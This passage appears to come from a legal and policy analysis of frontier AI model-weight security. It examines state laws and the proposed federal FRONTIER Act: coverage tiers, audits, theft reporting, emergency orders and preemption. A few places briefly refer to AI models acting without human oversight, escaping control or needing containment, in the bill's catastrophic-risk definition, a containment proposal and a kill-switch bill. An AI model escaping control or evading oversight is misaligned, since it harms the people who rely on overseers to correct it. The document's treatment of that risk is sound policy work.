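No known lawsuit, agency proposal or funding decision under the order has targeted the weight-security provisions in California, New York or Illinois. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* predicted that SB 53 and the RAISE Act might be among the laws Commerce would review. The administration has focused on laws about what AI systems produce and how they treat people.

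The order may still have influenced New York. Governor Kathy Hochul acted on the RAISE Act the day Trump signed the order, and DLA Piper (2025) suggested that this might be an example of a state softening its plans. The final act, which she signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law. But she might have wanted that anyway, since matching California's law makes compliance easier. Illinois went further than California in July 2026, seven months after the order, so the order didn't deter every state.

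### One national rule or several state ones

The administration wants a single, light national framework instead of 50 state ones, which Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) describes as discordant. The security of model weights is a good subject for a national rule because the likely thieves include foreign governments, the NSA knows far more about them than a state emergency agency does, and a company can't sensibly protect the same weights differently for each state. Spies would also have more places to look for reports about developers' weaknesses if 50 state offices held them.

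So far, though, the state laws conflict very little. The three laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously. A company can write one plan for all three states and follow the shortest of their reporting deadlines.

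New York can accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of its own, and Illinois can let a developer satisfy its whole act by following a federal standard that includes comparable audits. Congress could therefore create a national system without first abolishing the state ones.

Many state officials want Congress to pass AI legislation. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged it to establish a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The disagreement is over what should apply in the meantime. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal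 AI Regulatory Standard* describes one proposal that would bar some state laws for three years.

For now, the states have the better case on weight security. Their laws require little of a large developer beyond what it has promised to do, and blocking them would remove the main binding duty on developers without federal contracts without replacing it. The case for a national rule will be much stronger once such a rule exists and sets an actual level of protection.

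### The developer in Virginia

Suppose the developer with no federal contract had $2 billion in revenue last year and has customers in all three states. Since January 2026, it has had to publish a security plan and follow it. If it promised to isolate its weights and vet its staff, California can penalize it for not doing so. If it promised less, it can leave its servers as they are, and an Illinois auditor in 2028 may well find that it has complied.

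The president can't release the company from these duties by signing an order. The Justice Department could ask a court to block them, but the company would have to keep following its plan until a court or Congress blocked them.

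## Federal bills that would require developers to secure their weights

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require large AI developers to secure their model weights and let a federal official set minimum requirements. It would apply to developers with no federal contract, including those that keep all their weights in the United States. The bill did not appear to have advanced by early December, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

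### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report weight theft and other serious incidents |
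| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan that covers weight security; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the plan is good enough |

The spending test improves on California's law, which does not cover a laboratory that has billions from investors but little revenue. Under the federal bill, a laboratory with $60 million in sales over three years would be covered if it had also spent $1 billion. A laboratory with no product and no sales would still be exempt from the planning duty, however good its model was.

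The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill directs the official to consider advances in efficiency. Those advances will let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. If a future model with the abilities of Mythos 5 took only 10^25 operations to train, its developer would have no duties under the bill until Congress amended it.

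### The plan and the minimum requirements

Section 4(a) would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, much as the state laws do. Under section 4(a)(2)(G), the plan must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." "Nonpublic" is clearer than the state laws' "unreleased" because it plainly includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but can't download.

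Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require rules "establishing minimum requirements" for the plans, including the part about weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue the rules and would have to review them every year. If the rules required more than access logs and strong passwords, a developer could no longer comply by promising only those.

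How much more they could require is uncertain. The plan has to include "information relating to how" a developer carries out its cybersecurity. A company could argue that this lets the under secretary decide what the plan must describe, but not how well the company must protect its weights. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* would support this argument, because it calls the rulemaking authority "narrow." The company could also point out that the fines are for violating section 4, while the minimum requirements come from section 3.

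The government has the better reading. A minimum requirement would mean very little if a company could meet it by describing poor security in detail, and section 4 makes companies carry out their plans as well as write them. But since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the question without deferring to the under secretary. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding a sentence that lets the rules require particular security measures. It could also mention guards and staff vetting, which a court might not consider "cybersecurity."

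If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the minimum requirements would be due by August 28, and existing large developers would need their plans in place by March 1, 2028. Agencies often miss such deadlines, as CISA did with its incident-reporting rule. The planning duty would start on time even if the requirements were late, so for a while developers might again be following plans that don't have to meet any minimum requirements.

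### Two kinds of outside check

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own plan, and couldn't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Illinois will require nearly the same audit from 2028, and a company with an undemanding plan could easily pass either one.

An "independent verification organization" licensed by the under secretary would do a second, more thorough check of very large developers, assessing whether the company's plan and practices were adequate. It would report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and recommend fixes. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about them, and the organization would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.

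The standard for "enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which only partly covers weight security. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will help make a weapon, act dangerously without human oversight or escape control in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use, so the organization could object to a badly guarded server if a thief might use the model to build a cyberweapon, but not if the theft would only save a foreign competitor ten years of research.

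These organizations would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the job, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But an assessor that can't be sued for carelessness and is paid by the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient. The bill relies on the threat of losing the license to counter this.

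Developers would pay for the auditors and verification organizations. They would also pay a registration fee that would cover only the cost of the registry. Congress would have to fund the under secretary's other work, including writing the rules, licensing the organizations and reading the incident reports.

### Reporting a theft

Under the bill, any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident. The state laws use almost the same words, but they apply the term only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report espionage even if it harmed no one.

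A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of its weights, starting when it had good reason to believe the theft had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. This duty would apply to all frontier developers, including those too small to need a plan.

The definition might be too broad, because an engineer who opens a weights file out of curiosity has also gained unauthorized access. A developer could end up filing many reports about careless staff, which would make it harder for officials to spot the serious ones. A rule that separated copying from access would help.

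The under secretary would have to restrict the reports to people who need the information. But state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them, which would give spies more places to look for details of developers' weaknesses.

### What a 30-day violation would cost

A developer that violated section 4 would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The revenue figures in the first two rows below are the bill's three-year minimums divided by three.

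| Developer | Revenue per year | $30 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest "large" developer | $17 million | 180% |
| The smallest "very large" developer | $1.7 billion | 1.8% |
| OpenAI, at its rate in late 2025 | $20 billion | 0.15% |
| Google's parent company, in 2024 | $350 billion | 0.01% |

The fine could ruin a company at the bottom of the range, at least if it had no investors to cover it. OpenAI, by contrast, would have earned $30 million in about 13 hours at its 2025 rate. If protecting a large data center costs $4 billion, as in the earlier illustration, a company could pay the maximum daily fine for almost 11 years before the total exceeded that cost.

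Several violations at once would multiply the fine. More importantly, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to comply. For the richest developers, that order would be a more serious penalty than the fine, because a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court.

State attorneys general who had opted in could bring the same cases. This would make the duty more durable than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing by issuing a press release. If a president's Justice Department stopped bringing weight security cases, California could still sue. However, the Justice Department could suspend a state's case by filing its own over the same violations, and could then pursue the federal case slowly.

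### Orders to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." It works in stages:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Commerce Department must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence and share the information behind the order.
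3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
4. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings while the provisional order is still in force. It lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days.

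A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the statute was unconstitutional.

That is a serious gap. Commerce's export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and under section 8 a shutdown that long could begin and end as a provisional order without a judge ever deciding whether it was lawful. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticizing the president, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, could use such an order to take its best model off the market for several weeks. If a court could hear urgent challenges to provisional orders, the government could still act within hours.

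The emergency power could also force a company to improve its security, because an order may depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. Suppose the NSA learned that foreign hackers were inside a developer's network, close to the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon. The Secretary could forbid the developer to run the model until it had moved the weights to isolated storage, which most companies would do within a week.

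The power fits this case imperfectly. The bill mentions storage when it defines catastrophic risk, but the Secretary may only restrict "development, deployment, or internal use." A company could reply that the danger came from where the weights were stored, and it would be right that turning off the model would leave them there. The Secretary would have to argue that running the model kept the weights on connected servers, which is usually true.

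### Whether Commerce could send another export letter

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President," could limit a frontier model on the grounds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Another law could authorize such an action only if it expressly referred to section 8. A president who bypassed section 8 would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

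The June letter to Anthropic meets most of the exclusivity clause's conditions. Lutnick is a federal official, and the letter restricted the use of two frontier models. It is less clear whether imminent catastrophic risk was the reason he sent it "in whole or in substantial part," as the clause requires. The letter cited emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

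Anthropic would cite officials' statements at the time about a cyberweapon and the need to harden government systems first. Those statements suggest that officials feared a devastating attack, and a large cyberattack could easily cause $1 billion in damage. The words "substantial part" would also help Anthropic, because it wouldn't have to show that this fear was the only reason.

The government would answer that it was worried about espionage. Russia's GRU could use Fable 5 to read a rival's email without killing anyone or destroying any property. A judge who accepted this would rule that the exclusivity clause does not bar the letter, but the government would still have to rebut the argument that remote use is not an export.

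So the clause would probably have blocked the June letter if Anthropic could have proved the officials' motives, but it would not reliably block the next letter, because Commerce's lawyers would know what to leave out of it. The clause also has a perverse effect, because an official who believes a model could kill thousands must follow section 8, with its deadlines and findings, while one who cites a smaller danger can keep using export law without them. Congress could fix this by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of what it can do, whatever the size of the danger. The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would give Commerce clearer power over foreign users.

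Commerce could still use ordinary export licenses to improve weight security. The clause wouldn't affect a license condition meant to stop foreign spies from copying a model, because such a condition does not depend on an imminent catastrophe.

### Other ways to write the law

Congress had considered several designs. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. Under its section on cybersecurity standards for developers, the government would have set the standard directly instead of setting minimums for each company's own plan. This approach is simpler and avoids the argument over what a plan must contain. The bill died about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

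The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and bar developers from releasing a model without taking part. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act's $1 million is a maximum. The bill would require developers to cooperate with testing but not to secure their weights. They would have to give the department their code and weights on request, and the government would then have to protect its own copies of the country's best models. The Energy Department is better suited to this than most agencies because it has long experience guarding nuclear secrets.

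The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of that proposal in June 2026 to get comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft included an audit of weight security by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

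GAO would be a credible auditor because AI companies don't pay it, but it can't fine anyone or order repairs. Its audits end in a report with recommendations, and a developer that ignored the recommendations would face some embarrassment and perhaps a congressional hearing. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill addresses at least some of that complaint with minimum requirements, fines and emergency orders.

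Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with shutting models down. Being able to turn off a model is useful if it misbehaves, but a switch in the developer's data center can't turn off a stolen copy.

### Standards that go out of date

Attackers change their methods faster than agencies change their rules. RAND's view of what was achievable changed between 2024 and 2026, so a rule written in 2024 could easily have demanded too little by 2026. It could also have made companies keep paying for measures that no longer stopped attackers.

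The FRONTIER Act's yearly review would help, but it would not itself change the rule. The under secretary would still have to publish each change and take comments, which can be slow, as TSA's unfinished pipeline rule shows. It would be better to write the rule around results, as TSA did when it revised its pipeline directive in 2022, because such a rule would last longer than a list of approved products. For example, it could require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and let the company choose the method.

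However, results are harder to check than products. An inspector can see whether a company has installed a particular device, but has to understand the whole system to know whether one employee could get around it. This approach therefore depends on skilled assessors, who are scarce.

### Compliance in place of security

Security engineers also worry that audits reward paperwork. An engineer who spends a week collecting screenshots for an auditor isn't looking for intruders that week, and executives may treat a clean audit as proof that the company is safe. The worry applies most to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its own document.

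But too little outside checking is also a problem. Violations are widespread among water systems that certify their own compliance. Audits would probably waste some time, but without them many companies would probably ignore their duties.

The best test would be to hire experts to try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the developer's security is inadequate, even if it passed a checklist. The bill doesn't expressly require such attacks, although a verification organization could include them in its methods and the under secretary could make them a condition of the organization's license. Congress should probably require them.

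### Smaller and open-weight developers

Mitch and colleagues warned that strict requirements can keep small companies out of a market. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this. A company needs a security plan only after it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and a verification organization only after it has spent $10 billion. University laboratories and ordinary start-ups spend far less than this. The maximum fine would be hardest on a company that spends heavily but sells little, because it doesn't shrink with revenue. A cap based on a percentage of revenue would be fairer, and would deter Google more.

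Companies that publish their weights have a different complaint. They say a duty to guard weights makes no sense for files anyone can download. But the bill's duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, so these companies would have to protect their weights only until they published them. The rest of the bill would still apply. For instance, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment.

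The bill could also cover companies that only build on open models, because it counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning (additional training to adapt a model). Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $10,000 adapting it for dentists. The adapted model is over the threshold, so the start-up has arguably "trained" a frontier model and would have to publish a risk report and report security incidents. The sponsors surely didn't intend this. Congress could copy the exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which ignored additional training below a certain amount.

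### Replacing the state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. According to Trahan's summary, the targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. Section 9 has no end date, whereas the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years.

One set of rules is cheaper for developers than several. Replacing state rules with federal ones also looks good for weight security in the long run, since the states set no minimum level of protection and the federal rules could. But section 9 would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while the federal planning duty would start a year later. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its law, and the federal government would have nothing to enforce in its place. States could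 argue that their existing duties aren't "new," but delaying section 9 until the federal duty begins would be much safer.

The section may also leave states more power than its sponsors intended, because none of the three areas is security itself. A state law that ordered developers to keep their weights in isolated storage, without requiring a plan, an audit or a report, arguably wouldn't be covered. A company would have to argue that such a law conflicted with the federal minimum requirements. It might win if it could not comply with both, but a company can usually meet both a stricter state standard and a looser federal one.

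### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

The bill's supporters had wanted to move quickly. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, hoped a committee would amend the bill and vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 16, a bipartisan group led by Trahan and Representative Don Beyer urged House leaders to act on AI immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan,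 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The same day, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to say when his committee would vote on a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails, but said it might not be until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Even a committee vote might not have helped much, because House committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer and none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

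The November elections improved the chances of some federal AI law. Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has also asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

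But Trahan and Obernolte would have to introduce their bill again, and Democrats couldn't pass it alone. On those figures, Democrats would need five Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override him. Trump has a reason to veto the bill because it limits presidential power, although his accord with the companies left open the possibility of turning their promises into law.

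### The defense bill for 2027

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for a security requirement to become law soon, because Congress passes one every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 version, including section 1513 on the security of AI that the Pentagon buys.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). No final text appeared to be available by early December. An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Pentagon could plausibly learn of stolen weights through such a program, but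 reporting a theft would not prevent it.

In October, senators from both parties proposed a separate bill about commercial frontier models that the Pentagon already uses. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Neither would apply to a company without a contract.

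### The developer in Virginia under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the developer with no federal contract earned $3 billion over the past three years, $2 billion of it last year, and spent $6 billion on AI. It would be a large developer but not a very large one. A year after the FRONTIER Act became law, it would have to publish a plan for securing its weights, follow the plan and pay an auditor to check. If someone copied the weights, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

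The under secretary's rules would determine whether the company had to isolate the weights and vet its staff. If the rules required isolated storage and the company refused, 30 days of violation could cost it 1.5% of last year's revenue, and a court could then order it to comply. A new president couldn't cancel the duty by signing an order. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the under secretary, so a president who disliked the rules could have the department begin replacing them with weaker ones.
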